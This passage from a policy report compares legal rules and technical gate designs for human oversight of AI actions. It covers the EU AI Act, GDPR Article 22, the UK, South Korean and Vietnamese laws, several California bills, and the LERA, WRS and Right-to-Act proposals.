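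The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force can rely on this exception only if such a law exists, but legislatures can use it to remove the check in areas where a wrong match can lead to arrest or deportation.

The Act also comes closest here to identifying a responsible person. Article 12 requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified each result. An investigator can therefore find out who confirmed a wrong match, but Article 12 does not require that person to explain the decision.

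### The deployer's duties

Article 14 makes oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to carry it out. These people must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

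The article does not define these four terms. The clerk with 300 debt-collection proposals a day may be competent, well trained and free to reject any of them, and still lack the time to read the files. "Support" could well include enough time, but the article does not mention time, and it lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A drafter can close this gap by setting a maximum workload or a minimum review time.

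Whoever oversees the system, deployers must also monitor it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

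Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect must also request authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. An exception covers the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the linked personal data. The authority approves the use of the system in an investigation, not each match, and its approval may come after the system has been used. The police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

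All these duties fall on the organisation. An overseer may have to explain a missed error to a manager, but Article 26 does not require the overseer to answer to anyone outside the organisation. The Act's fines fall on the provider or deployer that broke the rules. Other laws determine who pays compensation for harm.

### When the EU duties apply

Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product law. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

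The rules will apply to high-risk systems put into service before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus has replaced the cut-off date of 2 August 2026 given in the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. Companies now have a reason to deploy early and then avoid significant changes, though avoiding them may be difficult with agents if replacing the underlying model counts as one.

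The amendments also narrow the range of systems Article 14 will cover. The European Parliament and Council explain that a safety component must be intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and that a system intended only to optimise performance does not qualify. An agent that shifts electricity load to cut costs is therefore harder to classify as high-risk. The Parliament and Council also moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of Annex I where the AI Act mostly does not apply directly. Sectoral law is to incorporate corresponding requirements later, so a rule on human validation of machinery settings may eventually come from machinery law.

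Articles 14 and 26 require nothing for systems that are not high-risk. The Act's general duty on AI literacy still applies, but the amendments weakened it. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. A company whose purchasing agent falls outside the high-risk rules could therefore comply with the Act by training its staff, without assigning anyone to oversee the agent.

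### Guidelines and standards

Official guidance on how to comply is still limited. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on Articles 25 and 26, which include both oversight articles, but it sets no deadline. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines cover only classification, and it promised guidelines on the requirements later. It had not published these by early December 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14.

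A European standard on oversight exists only as a draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, and DIN says it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It will probably be more useful to a provider designing a stop control than to a hospital deciding how many reviewers it needs.

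Once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. When the briefing was updated in October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Until the oversight standard is ready, providers have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means and defend their answer to a regulator.

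### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's account of the Commission's draft guidelines, this is because human involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which a system is intended. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a human reviewer can take a decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions.

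Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a bank's software refusing an online loan application. The article concerns decisions about individuals, so it does not cover an agent that deletes a company's database or trips a breaker. It also does not cover trivial decisions, such as refusing a €20 refund in most circumstances.

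An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards can all come after the decision has taken effect, so a borrower can ask a human to reconsider a refusal, but nobody has to approve the refusal beforehand. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a rewording under which a contract could justify an automated decision even where a human could have made it.

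If no exception applies, the organisation has to involve a human in the decision itself. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of that word in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. They require oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 by paying a clerk who sees only a score to click "confirm" on every refusal.

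This makes Article 22 an indirect human-in-the-loop rule. The controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process the data, can either have a human really take part in the decision or automate a decision that fits an exception. In both cases, the controller has the duties and faces fines and claims for compensation. The article does not make the reviewer answer for the result.

### The SCHUFA judgment

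A company can also split a decision so that the machine's part and the human's part happen in different organisations. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it explained the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions.

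The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the borrower the information that Article 22 decisions require, even though it knew how it had calculated the score. The bank would have owed her that information but did not have it.

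Under the judgment, a process can still count as automated when a person acts near the end of it. The same reasoning could apply to a company where an agent grades customers for fraud risk and an employee closes the accounts with the worst grades. If the employee nearly always follows the grade, the grading itself may count as the decision.

It is less clear how strongly someone has to rely on a score. The Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. If loan officers follow the score in 98% of cases, they may have read every file and found that the score was usually right, or they may have read none of them. Cases where the file contradicts the score are more informative. If an applicant's score is low because of a debt that the file shows is someone else's, an officer who is really deciding should notice and approve the loan. A regulator could check a sample of such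 cases instead of relying on the overall rate.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since rewritten it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). Ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful.

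The new test makes explicit what EU regulators had to infer from the word "solely". But whether a human was meaningfully involved now matters less, because the Act permits most significant decisions without such involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender can therefore let software refuse a loan on its own more easily than an EU lender can, provided someone is available to review complaints.

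Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in its September 2026 report on human rights and AI regulation that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The Committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

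The Committee also recommended a risk-based AI bill, an independent statutory oversight body and prior approval for high-risk systems. That approval would apply to a system as a whole, not to its individual actions. The government has not made these recommendations law.

Crick names three tests for whether human involvement is meaningful: controllability, authority and contestability. If any of them is missing, a human in the loop can hide that an institution has in practice handed the decision to a machine. For controllability, he considers not only the override button but also whether the right information reaches the person, whether they understand how the system can fail, and whether they have time to intervene. An organisation's rules can also make an override useless by discouraging people from using it.

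Contestability concerns the person affected by the decision, whom Article 14 of the AI Act largely leaves out. Someone refused a benefit may not know that AI influenced the refusal, and a general description of the system may not help them understand their own case. Crick therefore counts notice, reasons, challenge and redress as parts of the system that engineers and managers have to design. Under his tests, a benefits office could fail even if its caseworkers reviewed every decision carefully, because a claimant might still be unable to correct a wrong fact in the file.

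These are one adviser's tests and have no legal force, but they are useful for finding gaps in the laws. Article 26 covers the overseer's authority, and Article 22 and its British successor let people contest decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by some high-risk systems a right to an explanation, though Article 14 gives them no way to challenge a decision. Crick also cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that such policies often assume people can perform checks that the evidence suggests they cannot perform reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. If he is right, a law must do more than list what an overseer should be able to do.

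In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, states its oversight duty much more briefly than the EU's does. Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to arrange for human management and supervision of it. They must also have a risk management plan, measures to protect users, documentation, and explanations of the system's results as far as technically feasible. High-impact AI means systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, such as energy, health care and loan screening.

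The article does not list the abilities a supervisor must have or specify whether supervision must happen before, during or after an action. Under the article alone, a business could comply by having an operator approve each action or a manager watch a dashboard. The science ministry can publish more detailed measures and recommend that businesses follow them. This flexibility helps in a law that covers both power stations and loan software, but the statute gives businesses little guidance on what a supervisor should do when an action is carried out.

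Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, is broader. Under its principles, AI does not replace human authority and responsibility, and people must keep control of AI systems' decisions and behaviour and be able to intervene in them. Providers of high-risk systems must also design them for human supervision and intervention. These provisions do not require a person to approve each decision. An agent could therefore send 1,000 messages an hour while an employee with a stop control watched, although the employee would have little control over any single message.

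The Vietnamese law goes furthest on liability. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone managed and used it according to the rules, the deployer must compensate the injured person, with exceptions such as force majeure. The deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this. Injured people therefore don't have to show that a supervisor was careless, although the rule ensures only that they are compensated, not that anyone is held accountable.

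### The five demands in each law

The table compares the main provisions with the five demands a rule about humans and AI actions can make. The entries for the EU AI Act describe duties that will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

| Law | Person present | Power to stop | Prior approval of an action | Person who must answer | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, assigned overseers who can monitor the system | Yes | No, except that two people must confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions | No individual; provider and deployer have duties | Fines for organisations; other law covers compensation |
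| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if no exception allows a fully automated decision | No; human intervention on request in some cases | No formal sign-off, but a human must take part in the decision if no exception applies | No individual; the controller has duties | Fines and compensation, from the organisation |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Usually not | No; human intervention on request | Usually not | No individual; the controller has duties | Fines and compensation, from the organisation |
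| South Korea, Article 34 | Yes, human management and supervision | Not specified | No | No individual in the article; the business has duties | Fines for defying a corrective order; other law covers compensation |
| Vietnam, high-risk systems | Yes, human supervision | Yes, as an ability to intervene | No | No individual; provider and deployer have duties | The deployer compensates even if it followed the rules |

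## Laws that require a person to approve or confirm a decision

In 2025 and 2026 California's legislature considered several bills that would have required a person to approve an action, or confirm a decision, before it took effect. These bills went further than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which usually lets a system act as long as someone can stop it. Two bills on infrastructure failed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two others, on employment and health care, on 30 September 2026, after legislators reduced what the person has to do.

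### Approval of every action under SB 833

California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. The first version only declared an intention to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 833*. McNerney then replaced the proposed ban with a requirement for human approval. The last text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), covers state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure such as dams, energy and transport. By 1 July 2026, each agency would have had to ensure that a human monitored the system in real time and approved "any plan or action" before execution.

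This requirement is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and it covers a very wide range of actions because the bill sets no threshold for their consequences. For example, California's transport department has tried out AI that adjusts traffic signals using live traffic data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). Under the bill, an employee would have had to approve each change in signal timing as well as each release of water from a dam.

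The word "plan" might have reduced the burden, because if a system proposed a week of signal timings as one plan, an employee could arguably approve it once and let thousands of changes follow. The bill does not specify whether approving a plan also approves the steps that carry it out, so one agency might have needed a handful of approvals a week and another several thousand.

### The exception for disruptive approval

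An agency could skip prior approval if its oversight personnel determined that approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system". It would then have to review the system's actions periodically to ensure accuracy and reliability. Suppose an agency skips approval on these grounds for an AI system that controls the gates of a dam. If the system releases too much water on Tuesday, a reviewer might not discover the error until Friday, after homes have flooded.

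Real-time monitoring continues under the exception, so somebody might notice the gates opening on Tuesday, but the bill does not require the agency to give that person a way to stop the system.

An earlier version had a narrower exception. It covered only existing systems critical to state infrastructure, and only where human oversight would cause an immediate pause that would "destabilize" the system. But it removed both monitoring and approval without replacing either. The later exception leaves more oversight in place when an agency uses it, but many more systems could qualify because the test is whether approval disrupts the AI system, not whether the delay harms the public. Any system that acts every few seconds would lose most of its speed by waiting for a human, even if the wait harmed nobody.

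The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the exception, saying it lets each agency fit oversight to its circumstances. That makes sense for traffic signals, but the agency's own employees decide when approval is too disruptive, and the bill does not require them to record their reasons or get anyone else's agreement. The committee had reason to doubt such self-assessment. All 198 entities that responded to a state survey had reported using no high-risk automated decision systems, which the committee found hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in managing infrastructure.

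A drafter could keep an exception for cases where delay would endanger people, and require limits set beforehand in those cases. At the dam, a maximum release per hour would have reduced the flood.

### Cost and the end of SB 833

The bill had little political opposition at first. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in June 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). Industry groups led by TechNet objected to a requirement to report AI incidents, because the reports might expose confidential information. McNerney removed the requirement, and the committee thought this resolved the groups' main concern.

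The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that agencies might still spend tens of millions of dollars a year in total, depending on how many used such systems. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend about $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards, including six full-time positions. Watching one system around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness, so six people could do little more than staff one monitoring post.

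Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, argued that a safety incident would cost far more than the oversight. This is plausible for an accident that kills many people, but the comparison also depends on how likely an approver would be to prevent the accident, which neither the group nor the committee estimated.

In August 2025 the Appropriations Committee placed SB 833 on its suspense file, which is for bills with significant costs. The bill was held in committee on 13 August 2026 and lapsed at the end of the 2025–2026 session without a vote of the full Assembly. No reason appears in the published history, but cost is the most likely one.

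### SB 1011 and the reviewer's working conditions

McNerney had already introduced a second bill, SB 1011, in February 2026. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the bill would have required human oversight when electricity and gas utilities used AI. SB 833 covered only state agencies, so it would not have applied to privately owned utilities. McNerney said SB 1011 would ensure that AI supported human decision-making and did not replace it.

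The version of April 2026 addressed a problem that SB 833 had ignored, which is that an approver may be unable to refuse. The struck-out passages in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) show that reviewers would have needed:

- relevant expertise in the operations concerned;
- enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the output;
- authority to reject, change or defer it without suffering for doing so;
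- freedom from workflows, performance targets or pressure that made rejection impractical.

The third and fourth conditions are unusual in a bill on AI. An engineer may have full authority to reject a switching plan and still approve it because the utility measures engineers by how quickly they clear the queue. Under the fourth condition, the utility would have had to change that measure.

Legislators removed all four conditions in May. The legislative analysis *SB 1011* explains that giving the state's utilities commission more flexibility could reduce state costs. The amended bill would have required the commission to write standards by January 2028, including requirements for human approval of any "use" of AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally material. The commission could have met that wording by requiring one approval before a utility switched a system on, and none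 for individual actions. Utilities would still have had to employ enough people for "meaningful" review, but the commission would have decided how many were enough.

A committee passed the amended bill by five votes to two on 14 May. Two weeks later McNerney had it moved to the inactive file, and LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) lists no later action. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed at the end of the session.

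### Dismissal and discipline under SB 947

McNerney succeeded with a bill on employment, SB 947, which applies from 1 July 2027. Both houses passed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it. His concerns included its "unfocused notification" requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). SB 947 requires notice only after an employer has primarily relied on a system, and only to the worker concerned.

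The law covers automated decision systems, meaning software that produces scores, classifications or recommendations to assist or replace human judgment. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) creates different duties depending on how far the employer relies on the system:

- An employer may not rely solely on a system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- If the employer relies primarily on its output, a human must corroborate the decision, which means finding support for it in relevant information.
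- If the system plays a smaller part, the employer has neither to corroborate the decision nor to send the notice.

The employer may use the output to make the decision only after a human has corroborated it, and may not use it if the human finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer can still dismiss the worker on other evidence.

According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US state bans sole reliance in this way. But the law does not define "primarily", and employers have an incentive to describe the software as one factor among several. The law partly counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that a system was used, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. However, the clause is badly drafted. It first refers to a "disciplinary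 or deactivation decision" and later to a "disciplinary or termination decision", so an employer might argue that the burden does not shift when a worker is dismissed.

A bigger weakness is that the reviewer may check the decision against the same data that produced the system's output, instead of using managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. For example, warehouse software might recommend dismissing a packer because her handheld scanner recorded 90 idle minutes a day. The reviewer could open the scanner log, find the 90 minutes and corroborate the decision, even though the packer's supervisor had sent her to unload lorries, where nobody uses a scanner. A call to the supervisor would have revealed this, but the law does not require one.

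According to the legislative analysis *SB 947*, a previous version of the law would have required a reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used a system's output to assist such a decision. The final law requires less of the reviewer and applies to fewer decisions. A drafter could restore some of the protection with little added burden by requiring at least one piece of evidence that did not come from the system.

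When the employer announces the decision, it must give the worker a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also provide a human contact, explain the worker's right to a description of her own data, and mention the ban on retaliation. The packer could use that description to discover the 90 idle minutes and explain the role of the lorries, but she would already have lost her job.

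### What SB 947 costs employers

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) acknowledges that AI saves employers money but says human oversight is needed to prevent abuses. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) quotes Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which backed the legislation, as saying that workers now "can't be fired by an algorithm". This overstates the protection, since an algorithm can still supply the main reason for a dismissal if a human corroborates it. Neither supporter's statement estimates how much the checks will cost.

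Checking a single case probably costs little. Half an hour of review by a manager who costs $60 an hour comes to $30. An employer that complies with the law's notice rules can also skip substantially similar notices under most other state laws. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Comparing only the $30 and the $500, an employer would save money by skipping the check unless the chance of a penalty was above 6%. Punitive damages and legal fees make skipping it riskier, but the penalty alone is a weak deterrent for a company that dismisses thousands of people.

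### Clinical judgment under AB 1979

AB 1979, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from 1 January 2027. Its main duty concerns clinical decision support, meaning AI that produces predictions or recommendations about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. When such output informs a patient's care, the provider must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026).

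This duty requires that a professional be able to exercise judgment, but not that they do so. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records that the April version of AB 1979 would have required a professional to use independent judgment "when reviewing and approving a clinical decision" based on AI output. That version would also have prohibited decisions based solely on the output. Later amendments removed both requirements, according to the version history in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). A doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading the patient's file may be negligent, but the hospital can still comply with the duty if the doctor was free to disagree.

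The California Hospital Association had opposed the stricter wording. Its vice president Mark Farouk argued that a duty to "ensure" independent judgment created an "accountability mismatch", because the hospital would be legally responsible for something only the clinician could do (Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*). He is right that a hospital can't control what happens in a doctor's mind, but it does decide how many patients each doctor sees and whether rejecting a recommendation takes one click or a page of explanation. A duty to take reasonable steps can cover those choices. The association became neutral after the amendments, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026).

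AB 1979 is stricter about tasks that the law reserves for licensed people. A provider may not use AI to perform such a task "independently" or to direct unlicensed staff in performing it. Software may warn a nurse that a patient is deteriorating, but it may not prescribe a drug by itself. In effect, this requires a human in the loop for every reserved task, but AB 1979 does not specify how much that person must do. It is unclear whether AI acts independently when a doctor approves its prescriptions in bulk.

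The law sets no fine for breaking these rules, but the state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break them, and licensing boards can seek injunctions where a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A hospital that makes disagreement difficult but leaves every reserved task to licensed staff would be hard to penalise under these provisions.

### Protection for people who disagree with the AI

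Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding clinical decision support. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that he did not want the Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards. Because he objected to who would decide, a future bill could address his concern by giving those questions to the medical boards.

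AB 2575 would also have limited defendants' use of a clinician's failure to override the AI as a defence. Another Californian law, AB 316, stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, which is a separate argument from blaming the clinician. Without AB 2575, clinicians may risk their jobs if they override a system and damage to their reputations if they don't. The veto message did not discuss this provision.

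On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 903, which would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. He thought the bill's restrictions were too broad, including the requirement for direct approval of routine screening results. The bill had the same problem as SB 833, because it required approval without distinguishing routine results from serious ones.

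SB 947 prohibits retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law or help enforce it. It does not clearly protect a reviewer in the personnel department who refuses to corroborate a dismissal that a senior manager wants.

### The four measures compared

| Measure | What triggers the duty | What the human must do | Named person answerable? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 833, failed | AI proposes any plan or action in state-run critical infrastructure | Monitor in real time and approve before execution, or review periodically if approval is too disruptive | Partly; a designated employee runs the oversight but need not answer for each action | None in the last text |
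| SB 1011, failed | A utility's use of AI is high-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally material | Review and approve that use, under standards the commission would write | No | Violating the commission's orders is a crime, and the commission could prohibit a model |
| SB 947, law | An employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the decision | No; the notice gives a contact, who need not be the reviewer | $500 per violation, with punitive damages and legal fees possible |
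| AB 1979, law | AI output informs a patient's care | No set task, but a licensed person must remain able to judge independently and must perform reserved tasks | No individual named for each decision, though professionals answer to their licensing boards | No set fine; action by licensing boards |

SB 947 could become a responsibility rule with a small amendment requiring the notice to name the person who corroborated the decision. The packer would then know whom to ask about the missing call to her supervisor. But the employer chooses the reviewer and could pick a junior employee with no power to keep her on. The amendment would work better if it also required the named person to have the authority to cancel the dismissal.

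## Blocking execution until a person has authorised the action

Even when a law requires a person to approve an action, the software may still be able to carry it out without approval. Several designs published in 2026 would prevent this by blocking each high-consequence action until certain conditions hold. Linda Liu, an independent researcher, published two of them, LERA and WRS, in January 2026. She reports no implementation or trial of either. The LERA Institute's FAQ mentions an engineering branch, LERA Systems, but no working system.

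In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues described user approval as a standard safeguard for actions such as a large, irreversible payment. They also suggested that agents should periodically stop until a person reviewed and reauthorised them. They worried that people asked for many approvals would become a "rubber stamp", and asked whether a minimum review time would help. They thought GPT-4 could then complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, so they were mostly writing about agents that did not exist yet.

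### LERA's judgment layer and gate

Liu separates judgment from two things that software already does. Optimisation finds the best way to reach a goal, and execution carries out the chosen action. Judgment is deciding whether the system should act at all. For example, grid software may be able to find and carry out the cheapest way to reroute power, but an engineer may still decide that nobody should switch anything during a storm.

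LERA gives judgment its own place in the system, between the proposal and the action:

1. The AI system proposes an action.
2. The judgment layer, LERA-J, assesses the situation and decides whether the action may go ahead. It cannot carry out the action itself.
3. If the answer is yes, LERA-J sends a signal to the governance gate, LERA-G.
4. LERA-G checks that the signal is valid and came from LERA-J.
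5. Only then can the action take effect.

Every route to execution must pass through the gate, which blocks the action unless it receives a valid signal. Liu calls this "Default-Block" and contrasts it with systems that act unless someone interrupts them. Liu compares the gate to a circuit breaker, which lets current flow only when it is closed, so "closing" the gate permits the action rather than blocking it.

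Liu's gate is logically a condition, because the action can take effect only if a valid signal has arrived, although Liu insists that it is neither an approval step nor a conditional branch in a program. The useful part of the proposal is where engineers put that condition. If the check is part of the agent's own program, a fault in the agent may also disable the check. A gate in separate hardware or software can keep working when the agent fails.

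### The two axioms

Liu's first axiom is that execution depends on permission, however capable the system is. If a hospital installs a better model in the agent that controls a drug pump, the agent may choose better doses, but it gains no new permission to give them.

The other axiom is that execution must result from judgment, not just follow it. Suppose a manager approves a payment at 10:00, but the software would have sent it at 10:01 anyway. The approval came first but did not cause the payment. Under Liu's axiom, the payment must be impossible without the approval. An inspector could test this by withholding approval from a trial payment and checking that it is not sent.

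Neither axiom concerns the quality of the judgment, which Liu treats as a separate problem. A manager's approval therefore unblocks a payment whether the manager checked every line or didn't read it at all.

### Liu's case against human-in-the-loop review

Liu argues that most human-in-the-loop systems can still execute an action when no human has made a judgment. Approval workflows rely on staff to follow a procedure, and staff under time pressure may skip an approval or record it afterwards. An emergency stop works only once the action has begun.

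In the WRS paper, Liu adds that review often comes after an organisation has committed money or equipment. By then refusal is expensive, and the reviewer is under pressure to agree. For example, a manager may have to approve the purchase of a machine that is already on a lorry.

These criticisms apply to stop buttons and to approvals that exist only on paper, but not to a person who acts as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. Bank software that holds every transfer above $5,000 until a manager enters a code already blocks by default, because the money stays in the account if the manager goes home. Shavit and colleagues used "human-in-the-loop" for this kind of approval in 2023. Liu cites a 1992 book on remotely controlled robots and supervisory control for the claim about most implementations, and gives no survey of current systems.

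LERA is therefore closer to a well-enforced approval rule than Liu suggests. Its main lesson for drafters is to specify what the system does when approval is missing. The rule "a manager shall approve large transfers" does not, on its own, specify this.

### Who supplies the judgment

The gate can establish that a signal arrived from the judgment layer, but this does not show that a person made the decision. LERA-J may combine algorithmic analysis, rules and human judgment, and Liu doesn't set a minimum for the human part. The difference matters in a case like the bank's:

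| Arrangement | What happens if no person acts | Does a person decide on each transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy requires approval, but the software does not check for it | The transfer goes ahead | Only if staff follow the policy |
| The software holds the transfer until a manager approves it | Nothing | Yes |
| LERA, with a manager's decision required in the judgment layer | Nothing | Yes |
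| LERA, with only a fraud-scoring model in the judgment layer | The transfer goes ahead if the model gives a good score | No |

Liu might object to the last arrangement, because the LERA paper rules out a system that supplies its own judgment and places responsibility for irreversible consequences with people or "human-governed institutions". But the fraud model is separate from the agent that proposed the transfer, and a bank is an institution that people govern. Winston Battery sets a stricter requirement, that high-consequence execution must remain traceable to explicit human authorisation, but the bank could trace every transfer to the executive who authorised the fraud model in January.

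A drafter who wants a person to decide on each action has to require that the authorisation signal come from an identified person and refer to that action. The LERA Institute recognises that a reviewer may be rushed, misinformed or lack authority, and says that responsibility must be clearly anchored. However, Liu does not specify what the signal must contain, so a gate could accept it without storing anyone's name.

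### The WRS veto

WRS adds a further check after LERA. Liu describes LERA as filtering for responsibility and WRS as filtering for physical safety. Besides its rules for particular domains, WRS has core constraints that apply everywhere. A domain constraint can add a reason to block an action but can never permit something that the core constraints prohibit. With both designs in place, an action can take effect only if

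LERA-J has sent a valid signal **and** every applicable WRS constraint is satisfied.

Liu's battery rule, for example, forbids fast charging when the cells' temperatures differ too much. WRS blocks the charge even if an engineer approves it or starts it personally through an automated control system. Liu wants to protect people from "illusory control", in which they nominally approve an action, have no real power over the danger and take the legal blame afterwards.

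Putting the veto last helps because conditions may change while a person is deciding. If the cells overheat during the ten minutes the engineer spends reading the proposal, WRS can still stop the charge. Liu also allows engineers to build the veto into hardware that responds before anything moves, so the veto need not be slow even if the human decision was.

The WRS log records whether each action was permitted or blocked, and which constraints it satisfied or violated. Liu expects this to make responsibility much less ambiguous. The log would show that the battery's temperature prevented it from charging. But if the battery caught fire after a permitted charge, people might dispute whether the sensor was faulty or the limit too high, and an entry reading "satisfied" would settle neither question. WRS also relies on LERA, or another system before it, to identify the person responsible.

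### Required conditions and scores

A system that blocks actions by default still needs a way to decide when to allow them. Many systems add up favourable signals and act if the total is high enough. In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (April 2026), Lavi, an independent researcher, proposes a "Right-to-Act" rule in which no number of favourable signals can make up for a missing requirement.

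The rule looks at one decision *a*, described by its operation, context, target, scope and timing. Each required condition *C*ᵢ(*a*) is either 1, if it holds, or 0, if it does not. Then

*D*(*a*) = ALLOW if every *C*ᵢ(*a*) = 1, and NON-ACTION otherwise.

Non-action can mean deferring the decision, escalating it or asking for more information, so the system treats a missing condition as a normal outcome rather than an error.

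Suppose a bank gives a transfer 20 points for each of five signals: a familiar payee, a usual amount, a matching invoice, high model confidence and a manager's approval. The bank sends any transfer that scores at least 80, so it would send one that has every signal except the approval. Under Lavi's rule, approval is a required condition, so the bank could not send that transfer without it.

Lavi proves that a scoring system of this kind is not equivalent to a set of required conditions. The proof is correct, but it holds only if the other signals can reach the threshold without the missing one. If the bank raised its threshold to 100, every signal would become necessary and the score would block the transfer too. Lavi accepts this exception because the bank would then have turned its score into a set of required conditions. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning to check whether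 the other signals can add up to a pass without a supposedly mandatory approval.

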